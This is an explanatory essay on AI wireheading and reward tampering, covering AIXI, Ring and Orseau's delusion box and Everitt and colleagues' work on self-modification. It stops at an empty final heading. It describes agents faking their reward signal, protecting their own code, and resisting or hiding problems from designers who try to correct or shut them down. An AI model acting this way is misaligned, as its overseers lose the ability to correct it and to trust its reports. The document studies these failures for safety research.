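# Can an AI Be Given the Goal of Not Wireheading? Goal-Directed and Reward-Driven Agent Designs

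## What do wireheading, reward and goal mean?

Many AI systems choose or learn their actions using a reward, a number that people set up to indicate how well the system is doing. A system wireheads when it interferes with whatever produces that number, so that the reward goes up without the task being done. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a goal separate from its reward, in the hope that it would then have no reason to inflate the reward. Another is to make "do not wirehead" the goal itself. Both proposals depend on what reward, goal and interference mean, and researchers do not all use these words in the same way.

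### Rats, wires and science fiction

The idea of wireheading goes back to the early 1950s, when an electrode missed its target in a rat's brain. The psychologist James Olds, at McGill University, was studying a part of the midbrain that helps to control sleep. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of what followed. Olds gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it walked into corner A of a large box, and the rat kept going back there. By the second day he could steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction. Later, after the rat had gone without food for 24 hours, Olds put it on a T-shaped track with mash in both arms and the current available halfway down the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point, stopped there, and never reached the food.

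Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then measured this. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's commentary on the paper, *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the experimenters recorded how much of the time each rat spent pressing throughout. When the electrode was in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, the effect was so strong that Olds and Milner thought it might exceed that of any reward previously used on animals.

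Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported rates as high as 7,000 lever presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. To reach the lever, well-fed rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated more pain for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would tolerate for food.

The American writer Larry Niven later coined the word "wirehead" in his fiction for a person with an implant that feeds current to the pleasure centres of the brain. In his 1969 novella "The Organleggers", which SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) summarises, a detective finds an old friend dead and grinning after weeks of starving with such a device in his skull. Niven's stories also mention the rats and have them press the lever until they die, but the results Olds published in 1958 were less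 uniform. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

For AI researchers, these experiments showed that reward can be separated from what it normally accompanies. In an animal's ordinary life, reward comes with something the body needs, such as food. The current had the effect of food without any food. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the rats among its real examples of the problem. The comparison is imperfect because Olds installed the wire and the rat only pressed the lever, whereas researchers worry that a capable machine would find or build its own way to trigger reward.

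### Reward-driven and goal-directed agents

In the standard model of an artificial agent, described in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the agent and its environment interact in a loop. At each time step, the agent chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever information reaches the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that works with rewards, the percept consists of an observation, such as a picture of a room, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight than earlier ones.

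*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses chess as its running example. Suppose that an agent plays on a real board with a robot arm. A camera photographs the board, and a program on a nearby computer uses the photograph to return 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. That number is the agent's reward, and the program is the *reward function*, the rule that turns information about the world into the reward. A weak agent can raise its reward only by playing better, but a more capable one, whose arm can reach the camera and the computer, could also raise it by tampering with them.

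A *utility function*, the formal version of a goal, is a rule the agent itself uses to rank possible futures. For the chess agent, it could assign 1 to futures in which the agent has won on the board and −1 to futures in which it has lost. These are the same numbers as before, but they now depend on how the agent expects the board to be rather than on a report about the board.

Everitt and Hutter put the difference into two formulas, for the simplified case of an agent that acts once and receives one reward. A *reward-driven agent* chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

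V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

where *s* is a state of the world that the action might lead to and *r* is a reward that the agent might receive there. In words: go through every possible state and every possible reward in it, weight each reward by how probable it is, and add up the results. A *goal-directed agent*, which Everitt and Hutter call a utility agent, chooses the action with the highest value of

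V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s)

where *u* is its utility function. The reward no longer appears in the formula at all.

Take a move after which the agent expects to win seven times in ten and to lose the other three. If the camera and the program work properly, both agents value the move at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. They come apart over an action that changes the report and leaves the board as it was. The first formula counts a reward of 1 as worth 1 wherever it came from, and the second has no place to enter it. (Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that offers its user pleasant delusions in place of a real life.)

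The distinction between goal-directed and reward-driven agents is less sharp than the formulas make it look. In the self-modification paper, Everitt and colleagues define a utility function more broadly, as a rule that scores whole histories of actions and percepts. On that definition, a reward-driven agent also has a utility function, which equals the last reward received. The two designs then differ in what the function takes as its input.

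The main reason to build a reward-driven agent is that it is easy to control. A designer can give reward in proportion to how satisfied they are with the results, without ever writing down what they want. For a goal-directed agent, someone has to write down a utility function, and it has to apply to the agent's internal picture of the world, since the agent itself does the evaluating. That is manageable for chess positions but much harder for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter point out that it is harder still when the internal picture is inside a neural network that its designers cannot read.

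### Two places to interfere

The *intended reward* is the reward the designer means to give, which in the chess room is 1 for an actual win. The *observed reward* is the reward the agent receives. People who train agents normally assume the two are the same. Everitt and Hutter write the relation between them as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward that a referee with a true view of the board would give, *r* is the reward that reaches the agent, and *d* describes any change between the two. Normally *d* changes nothing, but if the agent has altered its sensor to report a win every time, *d* returns 1 regardless of the referee's verdict.

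An agent can make the two numbers differ by changing the rule that computes the reward, which Everitt and colleagues (2021) call *reward function tampering*. For example, the chess agent uses the keyboard to edit the scoring program so that it returns 1 for every photograph. The term also covers interfering with the program's output before it reaches the agent, or with the people who maintain the rule. Designers often train a reward function on human feedback and correct it as they go, so an agent that dodged a correction or sent itself a forged update would also be tampering. One of the paper's examples involves a real bug in some versions of a Super Mario game. A particular sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could in principle use this to set its score directly.

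The agent can also feed the rule false information without changing the rule itself, which is called *input tampering*. For example, the chess agent could tape a picture of a won position in front of the camera. The scoring program would then run as written and return 1. The same paper describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme version is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite all its observations before it receives them.

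Keeping these apart is useful in practice because the link between the board and the photograph is much harder to examine than the link between the photograph and the reward. Anyone can test a scoring program by giving it photographs and checking the answers. Checking what the camera would show in every possible state of the world would require putting the world into each of those states, which nobody can do.

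Everitt and colleagues define both kinds of tampering by reference to the designer's assumptions, because tampering can't be identified by its physical features alone. The computer that runs the scoring program is an object in the room, just as the board is, and moving a pawn also changes what the camera photographs. The designer assumes certain conditions under which the reward function will match the intended one, and a range within which the link between the world and the function's input may vary. If the camera sits on the agent's head, turning the head is ordinary variation but taping a picture over the lens is tampering, even though the camera accurately shows whatever is in front of it in both cases. So besides describing the environment and its rewards, somebody has to specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the agent should leave alone.

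### Gaming the rule, and what counts as wireheading

An agent can also get reward for behavior the designer didn't want without tampering with anything. Suppose the designer gives one point for every captured piece, assuming that captures go with good play. An agent that delays checkmate to capture the last few pawns will score very well. The photographs are accurate and the program is intact, but the rule rewards the wrong behavior. This is *specification gaming*, satisfying the literal terms of a task in an unintended way. In a well-known real case, a program that OpenAI trained in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled through the same three targets collecting points and never finished the race.

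The boundary between gaming and tampering is partly a matter of choice. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a kind of gaming, since a false input makes an unchanged rule give the wrong reward. For questions about goals, separating the two is more useful because their remedies differ. A better rule would stop the pawn-hunting, but even a perfect rule gives no protection against an agent that can replace it or feed it false inputs. A separate goal does not prevent gaming by itself. If the designer wrote "captured pieces" into the agent's utility function, the agent would hunt pawns exactly as before.

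"Wireheading" has no settled meaning either. Everitt and Hutter reserve it for agents that subvert the evidence or reward they receive, and leave self-modification to the companion paper. In that paper's example, a chess-playing agent types its moves into a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then has a perfect score and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. By 2021, Everitt and Hutter, writing with two others, use the word for tampering with the reward program or its output, and use a separate name for false inputs.

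Wireheading, in the broad sense that is most useful here, means raising one's own score by interfering with how it is produced. This includes reward function tampering and input tampering, but not specification gaming. It also includes an agent rewriting its own utility function to get a perfect score, because in a goal-directed agent that function is the rule that produces the score.

On these definitions, the question of whether an AI can have the goal of not wireheading has two parts. The first is whether a designer can specify a goal separately from reward, so that the agent ranks futures by what happens on the board rather than by reports about the board. The second is whether "do not wirehead" can be that goal. An agent with a goal about chess doesn't need a concept of wireheading, because it can leave the camera alone simply because taping a picture over the lens wins no games. But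 if the agent's goal is to avoid wireheading, it has to tell tampering from ordinary action, so its goal would have to include the designer's assumptions about which parts of the world are off limits.

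## Why would a reward-driven agent interfere with its own reward?

A reward-driven agent values a reward of 1 equally whether it won the game or edited the scoring program. It still might not edit the program, because it may not know that it can, and a failed attempt could make it lose games it would otherwise have won. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out how sure such an agent would have to be before it took the risk. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, an imaginary reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power.

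### AIXI, an ideal planner

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds it from a theory of prediction and a theory of decision.

The prediction part goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and lets the agent start with no knowledge of its world. The agent treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the world turns its actions into percepts. It discards only the programs that contradict what has happened so far, and it favors simpler explanations by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

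To choose an action, the agent considers every plan it could follow up to some future time. For each plan, it computes the weighted average of the total reward that the surviving programs predict, and it takes the first step of the plan with the highest average. It repeats the whole process when the next percept arrives.

No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which will ever finish. Theorists use it to study what is possible with unlimited computation. If an agent that reasons without mistakes still tampers with its reward, better reasoning does not prevent tampering.

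AIXI maximizes the total reward it receives, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the original model does not allow for an agent with any other aim. People who wanted useful work from it would therefore have to control the reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. But AIXI's experience would fit the hypothesis that reward comes when the programmers are pleased just as well as the hypothesis that it comes when the button is pressed. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similar ambiguity for an operator who types in rewards at a keyboard. As long as only the operator touches the keys, the agent cannot tell from its observations which hypothesis is right. An agent like AIXI would gain from an experiment to find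 out, because it could then choose its strategy accordingly.

In 2003, Hutter warned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that where no such people were involved, AIXI might hack into its reward directly. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) treats these as separate problems: corrupting the source of the reward and self-delusion. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist direct hacking because it was unlikely to help the agent survive in the long run, much as most people stay away from hard drugs. Ring and Orseau reached a different conclusion.

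### The delusion box

AIXI in its original form stands outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be reprogrammed by anything in the game. Ring and Orseau's first change was to give the player some control over the screen.

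They split the world into an inner environment, where things actually happen, and a *delusion box*, which stands between that environment and the agent. The box is a function *d*. If the inner environment sends out an observation *e*, the agent receives

o = d(e)

The agent itself writes the program for *d*. Each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary action that goes to the inner environment and a program that goes to the box. (Everitt and Hutter adapted their own function *d*, the one that stands between the referee's reward and the agent's, from this model.)

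In the chess room, the agent would send a move to the robot arm and a short program to the box. The room would return a photograph and a reward, which the program would process before they reached the agent. The initial program would leave both unchanged, but the agent could replace it with one that keeps the photograph and sets the reward to 1.

Whether the agent does so depends on *P*, the probability it assigns to a box existing. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, and *r* is the average reward the agent expects at each step if a box exists and the agent leaves it alone.

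Suppose first that the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. If not, the attempt might fail completely and bring in nothing. Trying is therefore worth at least

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

Now suppose that the agent doesn't try. If the box exists, it gets *r* on average. If there is no box, honest work might, at the very best, pay the full 1. Not trying is therefore worth at most

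P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The agent will certainly use the box once the first quantity is larger than the second. Collecting the terms in *P* gives P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. For an agent that expects 0.9, the figure is about 91%.

The agent with the higher reward needs to be more certain that the box exists, because it has less to gain. Using a box that exists adds 1 − r to each step, while trying to use one that doesn't exist could lose the agent as much as 1. At r = 0.5 the possible loss is twice the gain, so the odds that the box exists have to be better than 2 to 1. At r = 0.9 they have to be better than 10 to 1.

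The agent would switch at these thresholds at the latest, and could well switch earlier, because Ring and Orseau assumed that trying for a box that doesn't exist gives the worst possible result and that honest work gives the best. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, say because it could send its program and keep playing chess in the meantime, then any chance of a box would make it worth trying.

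Giving the agent high rewards would delay tampering, but only an agent that already expects a perfect score never has a reason to switch. At r = 0.99, the agent would still switch once its estimate of *P* exceeded 99%, and Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that exploration can bring that estimate as close to 1 as one likes. It would also defeat the reward's original purpose, because a reward that is nearly always close to 1 gives little information about how well the agent is doing.

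Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and Hibbard agrees that they fall short of complete proofs. But the results don't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting hypotheses, and Ring and Orseau make a similar argument about an agent whose goal concerns its observations. The step that gets *P* above the threshold is less secure, because the agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to become as sure of the box as the argument requires.

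### What happens in a small simulated world

A browser-based program illustrates both the argument and this gap in it. In *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University, Aslanides (2016) built simplified, computable versions of AIXI and placed them in small grid mazes. Normally the agent searches the maze for a tile that dispenses reward. In the wireheading demonstration, the maze also has a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every percept carries the largest reward the software can handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>.

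The agent plans six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser until the self-modification tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile instead. Once it reaches the tile, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

This illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because Aslanides put the tile in the maze and made it give enormously more reward than the dispenser. The agent also headed for the tile without having stepped on it before, so its model of the world must already have included what the tile does.

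In another of the thesis's experiments, the agent initially believes that the squares next to it are very probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, whereas it loses 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The maze has no traps, but the agent never moves, so it never finds out. An agent with the same belief about the scoring computer would never interfere with it. But that would depend on the agent happening to start with that belief, and a similar belief about the chessboard would stop it from playing chess.

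### An agent that can lose its code

So far, Ring and Orseau's agent has nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can damage the agent and the inner environment has no access to the program in the box. In a real chess room, somebody would probably notice the tampering. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.9 from each of its next ten games, and its operators would shut it down after the first faked win. Honest play would be worth 9 and tampering only 1, so the agent would play chess, but only as long as it expected the operators to catch any tampering.

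Ring and Orseau's second change was to put the agent's code inside the world, where events can rewrite it. (A separate, infinitely fast machine runs the code.) They then compared the reward-driven agent with a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 at every other step. They argued that the two would behave identically, under some rather special conditions:

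- The agent already knows exactly how its world works and has nothing left to learn.
- Only one other program can ever replace its code. This "simpleton" repeats the same action forever and makes the box output 0.
- The box can overwrite the reward and still let through all the information from the world, including what the true reward would have been.

As long as its code is intact, the agent does best by setting the box to 1, which gives it a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward falls to 0. The agent therefore receives 1 exactly when its original code is in place, which is also when the survival agent scores 1. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they will choose the same actions.

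In the chess room, an agent with a permanent faked win would have no further use for chess, but it would still care about anything that could end the faked win, such as a power cut or a technician coming to restore the scoring program. It could see the technician coming, because it has tampered only with the reward and not the photographs. Ring and Orseau also compare the box to drug use, but they point out that their agent, unlike a human user, can still reason and receive information from the world. That weakens Hutter's reason for expecting AIXI to resist. Wyeth and Hutter, citing work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, think AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

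Ring and Orseau expect the survival result to hold more generally, for learning agents and under "reasonable circumstances" in the real world, but their argument covers only the special case. The result also depends heavily on the condition about the simpleton. The agent protects its code only because the code keeps the reward coming, so it would have no reason to resist being replaced by a third program, a caretaker that only kept the box at 1 and fended off threats as well as the original could.

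The result also depends on whether rewards are positive or negative. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more percepts, and shows that AIXI-like agents treat it exactly like a reward of 0 forever. If rewards are never negative, a version of AIXI that knows its environment avoids certain death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death, because 0 is better than anything it could get by staying alive. Subtracting the same amount from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, even though this doesn't change which behavior is best in standard reinforcement learning.

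### Which agents the argument covers

An agent has reason to tamper with its reward signal if it plans to maximize the signal it receives, can find a way to change it, and expects more reward from changing it than from doing its task. The agent in the corner of the maze could not find a way to change its signal, and the chess agent with watchful operators did not expect to gain more by tampering. A designer could try to create either situation, but would then have to keep a capable agent ignorant or closely watched for as long as it ran.

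The first condition is different because Ring and Orseau's agent meets it by definition. They wrote the received reward into the formula the agent uses to choose its actions. A neural network may not meet this condition, even if it is trained with reward. Training uses reward to adjust the network's internal settings, and experiments are needed to find out whether the resulting network plans for reward. Ring and Orseau's result doesn't settle this, because it is about ideal planners. Wyeth and Hutter also note that today's most advanced systems learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

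## Would a goal-directed agent change its own goal, or let people change it?

A goal-directed chess agent gains nothing from a faked photograph, but its utility function is also code, which it might be able to replace with a function that always returns 1. The usual argument that it wouldn't do this is that it would evaluate the change using its current utility function, which gives a low score to becoming an agent that doesn't try to win.

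### The argument for keeping a goal

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, built this rule into a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. A Gödel machine begins with an ordinary strategy for acting in the world and a routine that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial code, utility function and environment (as far as the designers know it). When the routine proves that running a particular rewrite now would bring more utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof-searching routine. Because leaving the code as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, any rewrite that passes the test is also better than waiting for another one, provided the axioms are consistent.

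The utility function is part of the code too. Schmidhuber lets the machine change it only if the machine can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. For example, a machine whose utility is the number of games it wins would have to prove that it would win more games if it stopped counting them. The machine will miss some good rewrites, because it must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

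The rule protects whatever utility function the machine has. In Schmidhuber's main example, that function is the expected sum of future rewards. A machine with this function would not swap it for another, but it would still be a reward-driven agent. Schmidhuber also mentions environments where the most rewarding action is to activate a pleasure center repeatedly, as fast as possible. There the machine might delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher.

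Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, extended the argument to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. The transcript of a related talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), describes an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests that it burn them. If the agent adopted this goal, it would spend the rest of its existence working against its old one. Because a change of goal affects everything an agent does afterwards, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to work out exactly what their goals are and then guard them. He adds that the wording of the goal matters, since a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can increase the count directly.

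In his argument, Omohundro assumes that the agent foresees what a changed goal would lead to and judges the result by its current goal. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens when an agent does only one of these things, or neither.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of utility function for the next step. (In a second version, the agent chooses its next *policy*, the rule that picks its actions, and most of the results are the same.) They deliberately let the agent make any change at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. If an agent with this ability still refrains from harmful changes, the result also covers agents with fewer opportunities to change themselves.

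The agent gives each plan the value

V = E[u(h<sub>t</sub>) + γ × u(h<sub>t+1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup> × u(h<sub>t+2</sub>) + …]

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is the history up to and including step *t*, and *u* gives it a score between 0 and 1. E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The formula leaves open which utility function does the scoring and how the agent predicts its own later behavior. Everitt and colleagues fill these gaps in three ways:

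- A *hedonistic agent* scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant agent* scores every step with its present function. It predicts the future as though it would go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic agent* also scores every step with its present function, but it predicts what its modified successor would really do.

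The ignorant and realistic agents both use current-goal evaluation: they judge every predicted future by the goal they hold now. The hedonistic agent has a utility function but isn't goal-directed in this sense. Designers could easily build a hedonistic agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent designed to maximize its utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, has a hedonistic value function.

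An example with invented numbers shows how much the three differ. Suppose each step is a whole game of chess, the utility function gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the agent expects to win 60% of its games. With γ = 0.9, playing forever is worth 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. During the current game, the agent finds it can type a command that sets its utility function to "return 1" from then on. A successor with that function would have no reason to play well, and would win perhaps 5% of its games by luck.

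| Agent | Leave the function alone | Set it to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent counts a full point for every game, because that is what the new function will give. The ignorant agent predicts the same wins either way. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and very little from all the later ones.

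### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic chess players

Theorem 14 in the paper generalizes the first row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing "return 1" is an optimal plan, whatever has happened so far. No function can score a step higher than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example, and this plan reaches that maximum. The plan remains optimal even if the agent foresees that it will play badly afterwards, because the new function scores bad play at 1 as well.

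The agent's behavior after that is less certain. It might not care whether anyone switched it off. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would behave like Ring and Orseau's survival agent and be hard to stop. They don't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. It assumes *modification independence*, which means that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about the world depend directly on which modifications the agent has made. If two plans differ only in one self-modification, the ignorant agent predicts the same moves and the same games for both, so it values them equally. An ignorant chess agent would therefore have no reason to type the command or to avoid typing it.

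Since the agent is indifferent to modifying itself, the danger is that it will do so by accident. One of the paper's examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Agents designed as if they were outside their world, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense. But an agent could also know that it can modify itself and still use the ignorant formula, which becomes important when people want to correct it.

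The positive result, Theorem 16, is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally according to the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to adopt a successor policy that would respond badly to some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, this bad response lowers the plan's expected value. Keeping the original policy would have been worth more, so an optimal agent would have kept it. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor, and so on. The realistic chess agent predicts that it would win fewer games after typing the command, so it doesn't type it.

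Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. That guarantee is weaker than Theorem 16, since it also holds for the ignorant agent, which has other optimal policies that modify it badly. Theorem 16 covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

The theorem still permits harmless changes, such as making the code run faster. It also permits a successor that would play terribly in positions the agent will never reach. Similarly, Omohundro allows that if storing the utility function takes a lot of memory, an agent might do well to delete the parts it never expects to use.

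How much this achieves depends on what the original utility function measures. In the paper's version of the example, the chess agent's initial utility function equals the reward it has just received. A realistic agent with that function would refuse to change it to "return 1". But Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to report wins, which would bring it more reward.

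### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Everitt and colleagues describe part of their positive result as nearly tautological. A realistic agent does well by its original utility function because it chooses actions using a formula that maximizes that function. Omohundro's claim is broader, since he expects almost any sufficiently intelligent system to preserve its goals, even without a special formula. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the broader claim. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they argue that an agent which drops its goal makes no mistake about means and ends. The agent does what its goal requires until the change, and afterwards it no longer needs to take the means to a goal it no longer has. They call this the timing problem because the agent never fails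 to pursue a goal while it has it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objects that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is turning down something she needs to get one.

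In the same discussion, Southan describes a woman named Ronya whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. A commenter who judges Tuesday by Monday's goal counts one failure, but Southan counts none because Ronya no longer has the goal. By his count, she has no failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it, so she is as indifferent as the ignorant chess agent. That would change if an agent counted successes, such as games won, for as long as it had the goal, because dropping the goal would leave it with fewer.

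Another commenter asks how to write a formula for an agent that doesn't preserve its goals. If it maximized the sum of whatever values it had at each moment, it would immediately give itself goals that are very easy to achieve, which is the hedonistic agent again. Southan replies that the argument isn't about such agents, and grants that AI systems may well preserve their goals for other reasons, such as how people build them.

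Marian's critic seems right about anyone who cares how the wall ends up. But Southan and colleagues have good grounds for saying that intelligence alone doesn't determine whether an agent cares in that way. The hedonistic agent in Theorem 14 optimizes without error and still abandons its goal. A designer who is relying on goal preservation has to make sure that the agent judges the future by its present goal, and can't expect greater capability to ensure this.

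### Why the same agent resists correction

Under Theorem 16, an agent keeps its original goal whether or not that goal is the right one. Suppose the designer who wrote "captured pieces" into the utility function notices that the agent hunts pawns, and wants to replace the function with one about winning. A realistic agent can predict that its corrected successor will capture fewer pieces. The correction is therefore a loss by its current utility function, for the same reason that "return 1" was a loss to the agent that wanted to win. The agent would have reason to hide the problem or prevent the designer from fixing it.

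This agent lacks *corrigibility*, which means not resisting when people correct it, change it or shut it down. The 2016 model includes only changes the agent makes to itself, so Everitt and colleagues infer the conflict with corrigibility from their result rather than prove it. The inference seems safe, because the value the formula gives a change depends on its effects, not on who made it. Omohundro expects a chess robot to resist being switched off for similar reasons, since it can't play chess while it is off.

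Starting the agent without a goal and adding one later doesn't help. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivations has no motivation to learn. It needs some initial values, and most values give it a reason to block later updates. Armstrong considers the problem worse for an agent that has to learn its values while it works, because its current values then have many opportunities to influence the learning. Everitt and colleagues list two related failures. A realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't learn if its utility function changes as it learns, or into one that doesn't explore if its designers make it explore at some cost to its expected score.

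### Rocks, diamonds and a user

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues reproduce the conflict in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and it gets reward for what is in a goal area:

reward = diamond value × number of diamonds there + rock value × number of rocks there

Each of the two values is either +1 or −1. People want diamonds and no rocks, so the diamond value should be +1 and the rock value −1, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. Each value has its own tile in the grid, and its sign flips when the agent steps on that tile. A user stands on another tile and sets both values correctly when the agent passes. The designer assumes that the agent will neither walk around the user nor step on the value tiles. Doing either counts as reward function tampering.

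An ordinary reward-driven agent does best by setting both values to +1 and then collecting everything, rocks and diamonds alike.

To analyze why, Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if it lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even then, the agent may have no such reason, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

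The ordinary agent can influence its next reward by changing the next reward function. The designer would like it to influence the reward through the rocks and diamonds instead.

Current-goal evaluation removes the first chain by changing which rewards the agent adds up. The ordinary agent adds up R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>), the reward that the function in force at step *t* assigns to the state of the world at that step. An agent with current-goal evaluation, deciding at step *k*, adds up R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>). It scores every later state with the function in force at step *k*, so switching to a more generous function later would not raise its total.

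If an agent's reward function changes halfway through, the agent may spend a while pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI), and they describe two designs that differ in whether the agent takes it into account.

A *TI-considering* agent, which is the realistic agent of 2016 under a new name, foresees that a different reward function will make it act differently. This adds a chain to the diagram, in which its action affects the next reward function, which affects its next action, which affects how many rocks end up in the goal area. The agent scores that outcome with its present reward function. In the grid world, it collects rocks and has no incentive to inflate its reward, so it stays off the value tiles. But it also walks around the user who would have corrected its goal, which means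 it keeps the wrong goal.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as though it would choose all its later actions by its present reward function, even though it won't. Nothing in the plan depends on what the later reward function will be, so the chain disappears and the agent has no reason to avoid the user or visit the value tiles. It passes the user, gets the corrected function, and collects diamonds as people intended. Everitt and colleagues took the idea from Orseau and Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt.

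In the terms of the 2016 paper, this agent uses the ignorant formula. Its indifference to changes in its goal looked like a defect when the danger was "return 1", but here it lets the user correct the agent. The agent is just as indifferent to bad changes. If a value tile lay on the shortest route to a rock, the agent would walk over it and flip part of its own goal. It would resist a vandal no more than it would resist the user. It also doesn't seek correction, and the user in the grid world gets to fix the goal because the agent happens to come past.

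Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let people change it. Designers may also make this choice without noticing, when they pick a learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will choose the best available actions afterwards. The closely related SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA TI-considering.

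### When a present goal favors changing the goal

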